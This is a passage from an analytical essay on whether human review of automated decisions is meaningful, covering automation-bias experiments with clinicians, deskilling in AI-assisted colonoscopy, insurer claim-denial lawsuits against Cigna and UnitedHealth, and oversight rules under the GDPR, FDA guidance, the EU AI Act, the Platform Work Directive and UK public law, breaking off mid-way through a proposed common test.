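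Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support. When the model erred, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from better advice, or from greater willingness to accept good advice, rather than from catching more errors.

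Radiologists who received the ranked list did worse, following a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Some of this difference may reflect which cases the model got wrong in each format, but it is large enough to show that an organisation shouldn't assume a fuller output makes reviewers more critical.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which doctors and lay people judged images of skin conditions with the help of AI. When the AI was wrong, the lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer, and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation. The explanation also often made them more confident in the wrong answer. Primary care physicians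 were better at resisting bad explanations. They were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's answer alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

Many reviewers outside medicine are probably more like the lay participants. A clerk who reads a fluent explanation of why an applicant is a poor risk may have no independent way to judge whether it makes sense. The explanation could make an error harder for him to catch, even though it would help him meet a regulator's requirement that he understand the output.

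Citations carry a similar risk. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who began with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. This doesn't prove that citations caused the difference, because the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, and those already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously. But asking physicians to check the sources did not reliably keep them from abandoning a right answer.

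Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt appears to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models of different kinds supplied the ratings. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

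The uncertainty around this figure is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't show which part of the package worked. The trial may also overstate how well the method works. A second model can probably recognise an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one the first model made itself, since different models may miss the same errors. If all three models missed an error, the physician would see a reassuring green light beside it. Such a warning system also moves part of the reviewing from the human to other software, so a controller relying on it would still need to show what its reviewers added.

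Researchers have long suggested that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the output, so that they have something to compare it with. All of Chanda's physicians did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more without this step, but no group skipped it for comparison. The recorded first answers do make it possible to distinguish a physician who changed a correct answer to match CORA's wrong one from a physician who would have made the same error alone.

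Older studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance on automation, and that people are more critical of automated output when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Much of this research took place in aircraft cockpits, so it applies only loosely to someone processing loan applications. It still supports the Spanish regulator's decision to treat time as a separate condition of meaningful review.

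Whom reviewers answer to also matters. In Allegheny County, staff had to justify themselves to a supervisor if they rejected the highest scores, but not if they followed them. This could easily encourage staff to agree with the system, although they still declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's interviews mainly saw themselves as representing their employer. Making them more accountable to an employer who was satisfied with a discriminatory model would not help applicants. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, though a lender can get that feedback only for the loans it grants.

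### Whether reviewers keep the skills they need

A reviewer who is good at catching errors when a system is introduced may get worse at it after relying on the system for months. Researchers can study this in colonoscopy because some clinics use software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, and doctors can also work without it. If a doctor gets worse at finding polyps herself, she is more likely to make an omission error by overlooking a polyp that the software missed.

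Budzyń and colleagues published the first study of this possibility in 2025, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

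Zhou points out several weaknesses in the study. The patients seen before and after the exposure to AI differed, and adjusting for the known differences may not have been enough. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It also included too few colonoscopies to follow individual doctors. The decline may be real, but the study can't establish that exposure to AI caused it.

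A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
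|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they were using the AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse by the end. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own range of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps with it. Both studies are therefore compatible with a moderate loss of skill, although their outcome measures differed slightly.

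The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because the comparison was planned in advance and covered the same doctors in all three phases. But it was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Even these doctors had performed at least 100 before the trial began. The Polish doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County had also learned their work without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who start after a system is in place would be as good at noticing its errors. That question can't be answered from these studies, and a growing share of reviewers will never have done the job without the software.

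## When clinical software, and not the clinician, decides

Clinical decision software gives a diagnosis, risk score, priority or treatment recommendation for a patient. Doctors are better placed than most reviewers to catch a wrong output, because they can examine the patient or order another test. In some uses a doctor treats the output as one sign among many, but in others it takes effect before any clinician has seen the case and had a chance to check it.

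The EU regulators' guidelines class decisions about access to health services as having significant effects, so the harder questions are usually what the decision is and whether a clinician took part in it. In *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial en la asistencia sanitaria*, Lazcoz Moratinos (2025) holds clinicians to the same standards of authority and competence as other reviewers.

### An alert that the doctor can ignore

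Suppose software monitors the records of patients on a ward and alerts a doctor when one of them may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examines the patient and decides whether to start antibiotics. The decision is the choice of treatment, which is significant. Her involvement is meaningful because she has evidence that the software lacks, but it would not be meaningful if hospital policy required her to give antibiotics after every alert.

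Doctors who receive too many alerts may start dismissing them without looking. That is bad medicine, but the result is hard to call an automated decision, because the doctor did the opposite of what the software suggested. A patient harmed this way would have to rely on medical negligence law.

Patients without an alert are a harder case, and whether the software supports or replaces human decisions about them depends on the hospital's practice. If nurses still check everyone every four hours, the absence of an alert has very little effect. If the hospital reduces those checks for patients without an alert, the software is deciding who gets a nurse's attention, and no human takes part in that decision for a patient whose sepsis it misses.

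### A score that orders a waiting list

A clinic has 200 patients waiting, sees ten a week, and ranks them by a risk score. The patient in tenth place sees a specialist this week, while the patient in 150th place waits about 15 weeks, or longer if people with higher scores join the list. The specialist will give each patient her full attention when she decides on treatment, but she will have had no part in deciding how long they waited.

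Whether that decision is significant depends on the illness. Fifteen weeks can change the outcome for someone with an undiagnosed cancer but may only be a nuisance for someone with a mild, stable rash. A clinic often can't tell these patients apart before the appointment, so it would be wise to treat every place on the list as potentially significant.

A consultant could be meaningfully involved by reading each referral letter alongside the score and moving patients up or down the list before the clinic uses it. Reading only the letters of the top 30 patients would not be enough, because a patient whose score is wrongly low will be near the bottom. Letting patients telephone to ask for an earlier date is human intervention, but it helps only those who suspect that something is wrong.

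Ranking also creates a difficulty that loan decisions don't have, because moving one patient changes other patients' places. If the consultant moves 30 patients from the bottom of the list to the top, the patient in tenth place drops to fortieth and waits three weeks longer. The consultant has influenced his place, but she has not been meaningfully involved in the decision about him unless she also considered his case.

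### Scans that no one reads

Some software could go further and clear normal scans by itself. If a hospital let it issue a "normal" report on every chest X-ray in which it found nothing abnormal, radiologists would read only the rest. They would have no part in the results of the patients whose scans the software cleared, however carefully they read the others.

Another doctor may still be involved. If a general practitioner ordered the X-ray because of a cough, she receives the report and decides what to do next. She probably can't reread the image, but she knows if the patient has been losing weight or coughing blood, and she can order a more detailed scan despite the normal result. The decision about the patient's care can have meaningful human involvement even though the reading of the X-ray had none. In a screening programme, which invites people without symptoms, there may be no such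 doctor. The result then goes straight to the person screened, and the software has in effect decided that nobody will investigate further.

A correct "normal" result does that person no harm, but a wrong one may leave a cancer untreated. If only actual effects counted, the software would make significant decisions only about the people it wrongly cleared, and the hospital doesn't know who they are. Here at least, possible effects have to count in law. On that view, clearing a screening scan without a human reader is a solely automated significant decision for everyone screened, even if the software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do.

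### Stricter conditions for health data

A hospital in the EU that lets software alone issue screening results needs the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, because the software uses health data. Hospitals normally process health data on a different ground, Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR, which covers diagnosis and treatment under the responsibility of professionals who owe a duty of secrecy. Article 22(4) does not allow solely automated decisions on that ground. A hospital may therefore rely on Article 9(2)(h) to have software analyse an X-ray for a radiologist, but not to let the software issue the result alone.

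The UK's Article 22B has much the same effect. It covers decisions based even partly on health data, so a hospital could not avoid it by adding a patient's postcode and age to the model. Without the patient's consent, a substantial public interest is not enough by itself. A National Health Service hospital ordinarily has no contract with its patients to rely on, so it would also need a law that requires or authorises the decision.

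Consent requires that the patient be free to refuse, so the hospital has to offer her a human reading on comparable terms. If that reading took six weeks longer, an anxious patient would have little choice. A hospital that relies on consent therefore has to keep enough radiologists for everyone who might refuse, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

These conditions make the involvement test more important in medicine than in lending. A UK bank whose clerk is not meaningfully involved has to add safeguards, while a hospital in the same position may have to stop automating the decision. Hospitals therefore have equally strong reasons to involve a clinician and to exaggerate what the clinician does.

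### An insurer's recommendation to refuse payment

In the fourth use, the patient's doctor has already recommended or provided the care, and an insurer's software recommends not paying for it. The decision is the insurer's refusal to pay, and any clinician involved in it works for the insurer and usually knows the patient only from a file. A refusal during treatment may force the patient to leave a facility or pay for it herself, while a refusal afterwards leaves her with a bill that may be small or ruinous.

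Two American lawsuits concern refusals of this kind. They are based on insurance and benefits law, so the courts will not interpret the GDPR, but the cases raise the same questions about a reviewer's time and independence.

#### Cigna and the time for review

A lawsuit filed in July 2023 alleges that the insurer Cigna used its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

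At that rate a doctor would get through 3,000 claims an hour. She could not open the files, let alone assess them, so her involvement would not be meaningful under the standard of any regulator that requires real analysis. The rate is an average, so a doctor might read a few claims properly and approve the rest in batches, but the patients in those batches would still have had no review.

Cigna has said that PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures after treatment, so nobody is denied care. This bears mainly on whether the decision has a significant effect. An unpaid bill for a cheap test affects most people less than losing a hospital bed, though it can still hurt someone with little money. The reply also suggests that there was nothing for the doctor to judge. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, matching the codes settles the claim, and spending an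 hour on it instead of 1.2 seconds wouldn't change the result. But then the doctor's approval adds nothing, and the insurer can't present it as a medical review. If the test might have been necessary for this patient, someone had to read her record to find out.

In court, Cigna has also argued that PxDx did not process some of the plaintiffs' insurance claims. The judge accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that his order of 30 March 2025 let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them.

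Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent a wider class, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The trial was already scheduled for the end of November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. As of the August filing, neither court had ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

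#### UnitedHealth and the freedom to disagree

The UnitedHealth case concerns older people who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. They belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public scheme for older people. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managed this care using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility from the records of similar patients.

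The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these estimates replace doctors' judgment. Some plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 for further care after being refused coverage, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. An earlier investigation by the health news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

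For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A target that strict for every patient would leave staff almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average across many patients, staff could still depart from individual estimates, but they would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones. In either case, the target would give employees a reason not to disagree with an estimate, even if they had full authority to do so.

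UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training and review each patient's clinical information. The company says that only these physicians refuse coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

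If this is accurate, the physicians' involvement could well be meaningful. But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to stay. The tool can therefore influence when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if no physician looks at its estimate. Setting a review date is not a refusal, and the coordinator has the final say on the date. If the physician reviews each case afresh and often extends the stay, the estimate only affects when the review happens. If refusals nearly always follow the estimated date, the estimate is closer to the credit score that decided loans in the SCHUFA case.

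The alleged target reportedly covered "clinical employees", which might mean the coordinators, the physicians or both. Pressure on coordinators would affect which cases reach a physician, while pressure on physicians would undermine the refusals themselves. Records of pay and discipline could help to show which group the target covered. UnitedHealth objected to producing them as irrelevant and burdensome, though it agreed to disclose its criteria for evaluating medical directors. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories.

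The best-known figure in the case is weaker evidence. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knew its model "has a 90% error rate", as quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). They base this number on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower. The figure also measures refusals, which the company says physicians made, rather than the accuracy of nH Predict's estimates. It does suggest that whoever first reviewed the appealed cases missed a great deal.

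The court may never have to decide how good the physicians' review was. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving only those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept to that. If physicians signed the refusals but simply followed the estimates, the court would have to decide whether a signature is enough to make a decision the physician's own. Data protection lawyers disagree about the same question when they interpret the word "meaningful".

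No court had certified a class when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines in its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

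#### California's rule for medical necessity

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care is not necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the process, but the software may not base its result solely on data about groups of patients.

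This is stricter than Article 22 in that an insurer can't avoid it by obtaining the patient's consent. It also specifies what the reviewer must consider, which would rule out a 1.2-second review of any claim that depended on medical necessity. The Act is less clear about independence, since a physician who reads the whole record but fears for her job if she departs from an estimate seems to satisfy its wording. The Act would probably not have helped the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

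### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks whether a clinician can review a recommendation, but for a different purpose. It regulates medical devices, and a 2016 statute excludes some clinical decision software from that category. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

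- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by identifying the software's inputs, explaining its method in plain language, and describing the data used to develop it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's information. One of the agency's examples, which ranks cancer drugs using published studies, passes because it gives the doctor the full studies and identifies those that best match her patient. Another, which suggests follow-up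 after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the training data resemble her patients, or which factors mattered most.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and automation bias increases under pressure. A tool that predicts heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can avoid regulation as a device, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours.

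In January, the agency moved this limit on urgent uses from its discussion of the third criterion to its discussion of the fourth. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes the overall approach to urgent uses as unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not said which decisions count as time-critical. The revision loosens the policy on software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

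According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, and its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include draft guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

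The FDA's test resembles the regulators' criteria for human reviewers, but it concerns what a product allows a professional to do, whereas data protection law concerns what somebody actually did before a decision about a particular patient. A product can therefore meet or fail the FDA's test whether or not human involvement in a given decision was meaningful.

| Use of the software | FDA's test | Data protection law |
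|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm, after which a doctor examines the patient | Device | Meaningful human involvement |
| Screening scans cleared without a reader | Device | Solely automated |
| Ranked cancer drugs, which a doctor weighs against the patient's record | Not a device | Meaningful human involvement |
| Ranked cancer drugs, of which a doctor always prescribes the first without reading | Not a device | Solely automated |

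Failing the two tests also has different consequences. Software that fails the FDA's test is regulated for safety and effectiveness, which may protect every patient on whom doctors use it. If a decision fails the data protection test, the person affected gains rights and the law restricts what the hospital may do. To show that its doctors were meaningfully involved, a European hospital would need evidence of how they used the product, and could not rely on the product's status in the United States.

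### Whether doctors can review software they cannot inspect

Some critics doubt that a doctor can ever be meaningfully involved if nobody can follow how the software reached its result. Fisher (2019), in *The GDPR v Machine Learning Algorithms*, starts with a simple stroke-risk score based on eight questions about age, sex, blood pressure and the like, two of which count double. A doctor can work it out on paper and see if a wrong entry has raised the total, whereas a complex model may combine thousands of variables in ways that no human can follow. Fisher expects doctors to over-rely on such models, whether by choice or because of insurance. He concludes that their involvement will be "illusory" and that they will carry out decisions they can't explain, like the minor officials in Kafka's *The Trial*.

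Doctors already rely on tests whose workings they can't inspect. Few could explain how a laboratory analyser measures potassium in a blood sample, yet they do catch wrong results. If the result is dangerously high but the patient feels well and has a normal heart tracing, the doctor may suspect that blood cells burst in the sample tube and order a second test. To do this, she needs to know when the test is unreliable and have other evidence to compare it with, but she doesn't need to understand how the machine works.

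This is a good answer to the general claim that opacity makes involvement illusory. The experiments on explanations also support it, since showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reliably help them reject its errors. But the comparison with laboratory tests is weaker for some software than for others. A potassium test measures one narrow thing and the doctor still decides on treatment, whereas software that recommends a treatment has already weighed the evidence for her. She can also repeat a potassium test within the hour, but she can only check a prediction that a patient will die within a year by waiting.

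Another difference is that doctors can trust laboratory results partly because somebody else has examined the equipment. If software calculates a potassium level from an analyser's signal, the FDA regulates that software as a device. The result itself counts as ordinary medical information that a doctor or another program can use. Outside scrutiny can make it reasonable to rely on an opaque model, but it doesn't mean that the doctor who relies on it has reviewed anything. If a hospital gave treatment automatically whenever potassium passed a certain level, the decision would not be a doctor's, however accurate the analyser was.

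Opacity therefore matters most when the output comes close to being the decision and the clinician has little else to go on. A doctor who receives an unexplained sepsis alert can examine the patient, but an insurer's physician who receives an unexplained discharge date and a file with little information is in the position Fisher feared. Explaining the model might help her a little, but she would probably learn more from the patient's full record and a call to the nursing facility.

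## Whether one test can serve several laws

A hospital that uses software to rank its waiting list must comply with more than data protection law. The EU's AI Act will require people to oversee the software, and a UK court could ask whether the hospital knew enough about the score to rely on it. If these laws have enough in common, one test of human control could satisfy them all, and the hospital would only have to organise its consultant's work once.

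### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 binds providers, the companies that develop a system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

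The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as the hospital. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

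Neither article requires anyone to look at each decision, except when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. For other systems, an overseer could comply while watching statistics on a dashboard, provided they could intervene in a particular case when necessary.

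*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn a consultant not to trust the score blindly, but the hospital decides how many referral letters she must read in an afternoon.

Human involvement also has different effects under different laws. If a bank officer is meaningfully involved in refusing a loan, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank's scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", which depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and how people use the output can help to show that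 the task is narrow. But adding a reviewer is not enough to qualify, and a system that profiles people can't be exempt.

The draft also treats linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the draft's requirements by splitting scoring and selection between two programs, whereas under data protection law the same split makes it hard to tell which step is the decision.

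The high-risk list has gaps, however. The European Commission's *Essential Services* places software for handling health insurance claims outside the Act's insurance category. A private insurer's tool for refusing payment, like those in the American lawsuits, could therefore not be subject to the oversight duties. Under the GDPR, a refusal that no doctor properly reviewed could still count as a significant decision based solely on automated processing.

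None of these oversight duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties and left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits
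- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, a group in which Cooley, a law firm, includes medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply

The rules do not apply to private organisations' existing systems unless their design changes significantly. Cooley gives 2030 as the compliance date for public-authority systems in general, but the regulation sets that date in a provision about existing systems. A public hospital that buys a newly launched system in 2029 should therefore not expect to have until 2030 to comply.

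The regulation also softened the Act's general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. It kept Article 26's requirement that the people overseeing high-risk systems be competent, so a hospital can't rely on the softer duty when it chooses them. Once Article 26 applies, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far to fine its public authorities.

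### Human decisions and review in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies, such as Uber, that organise work through an app or website. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contract or consent.

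Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. These rights also cover decisions that a system supported but did not make, so a platform can't avoid them by showing that an employee was meaningfully involved. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines on the same scale as under the GDPR.

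The Directive also requires supervision of the system as a whole. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff responsible need competence, training and authority to override decisions. The Directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work, while the AI Act gives no comparable protection to the people who oversee AI systems.

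Uber's argument that its temporary fraud blocks were usually brief would have been weaker if these rules had applied, because even a short suspension needs a human decision. But the Directive doesn't define what taking a decision involves. An employee who confirms every suspension without opening the file might satisfy its wording, unless courts borrow the idea of meaningful involvement from data protection law.

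### The UK duty to make reasonable inquiries

Under UK public law, what an official knew before deciding is relevant. This law binds public authorities. Courts enforce it through judicial review, where they ordinarily examine whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without those teachers. Lord Diplock asked whether the Education Secretary had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

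*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies this duty to officials who act on AI recommendations. The UK's Article 22C safeguards do not cover these decisions when an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the result. Such cases are common because many automated government systems leave a human in the process, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) points out.

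Huq starts from the rule that an official needs enough information to decide rationally. If the official relies substantially on a system's recommendation, the quality of that recommendation becomes central to the decision. That quality depends on the system's training data, design and testing, which the official can't assess from the claimant's file. Huq therefore argues that reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it should go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output.

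An official could therefore be meaningfully involved under data protection law and still breach the duty to inquire. Suppose she reads the whole file of a man claiming disability benefit and gives some weight to an AI score. If her department has never checked whether the score works for people with his condition, reading his file carefully does not make up for the missing check.

Huq discusses the position of the administrative law scholar Paul Craig, who questions whether the existing standard of review is demanding enough. Under that standard, known as *Wednesbury* after a 1947 case, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries made were sufficient. It does not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Craig argues for a stricter duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. As an alternative to *Wednesbury*, he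 suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because what a rational official needs to know depends on the circumstances.

Craig and Huq would probably agree about a department that had checked nothing. A department that accepted the supplier's accuracy figures without testing the system on its own claimants is a harder case. A court might consider this unwise but not irrational, and then only Craig's approach would help the claimant. Partial checks like this are probably more common than complete neglect, which favours Craig's approach when someone's income or home is at stake.

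Under either approach, the claimant needs evidence about the system. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that judicial review ordinarily proceeds without oral evidence, expert evidence or orders to disclose documents. Courts rely instead on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales thinks claimants may need to see a system's code, and courts may have to allow expert evidence and cross-examination, which would be slow and expensive. A claim that the authority never tested the system is easier to prove, because the authority will have no results to show.

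Public law also forbids an authority to fetter its discretion or, in general, to delegate it, so an official who adopted every recommendation might act unlawfully however good the system was. If a claimant wins, the court can quash the decision, and the authority usually has to decide again. In England and Wales, however, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. A claimant could therefore prove that an official made no proper inquiry and still get no remedy because the system's score was right.

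### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a philosophical account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were responding to the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. Their account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons.

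Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects.

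Tracking, like the question of whether a reviewer would have changed a wrong output, concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. But the philosophical account asks this about the whole system, including the people and institutions around it. A waiting list that correctly moved patients up when their symptoms worsened could satisfy tracking without a reviewer. If the hospital's managers understood the system and answered for it, the list could also satisfy tracing. Data protection law would still class the ranking as solely automated, because designing or managing the system does not amount to involvement in a patient's case.

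The account is stricter about a clerk who presses a button after each recommendation. His presence doesn't help meet the tracking condition, and he can't meet the tracing condition if he doesn't understand what the system can do.

| Standard | Whom it binds | Case or system | When a human must act | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection's involvement condition | Controllers | Each case | Before the decision takes effect | Prohibition with exceptions in the EU; mainly safeguards in the UK |
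| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers | Mainly the system | While the system is in use | Fines or orders to correct or withdraw the system |
| Platform Work Directive | Labour platforms | Both | Before suspending or closing an account, on request, and in regular evaluations | Correction or compensation, and fines |
| UK duty to inquire | Public authorities | Each decision, including what the authority knew about the system | Before deciding | The court may quash the decision |
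| Meaningful human control | Nobody, in law | The system and the people around it | At any stage of design or use | Possibly nobody is responsible for the outcome |

### A candidate common test

No law or regulator has adopted the following test. It is a synthesis of the regulators' criteria for reviewers, the standards above and the experiments on automation bias. On this test, humans have sufficient control over a decision if:

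1. a person reviews the case before the output takes effect
2. she has authority to change the result and won't suffer for using it
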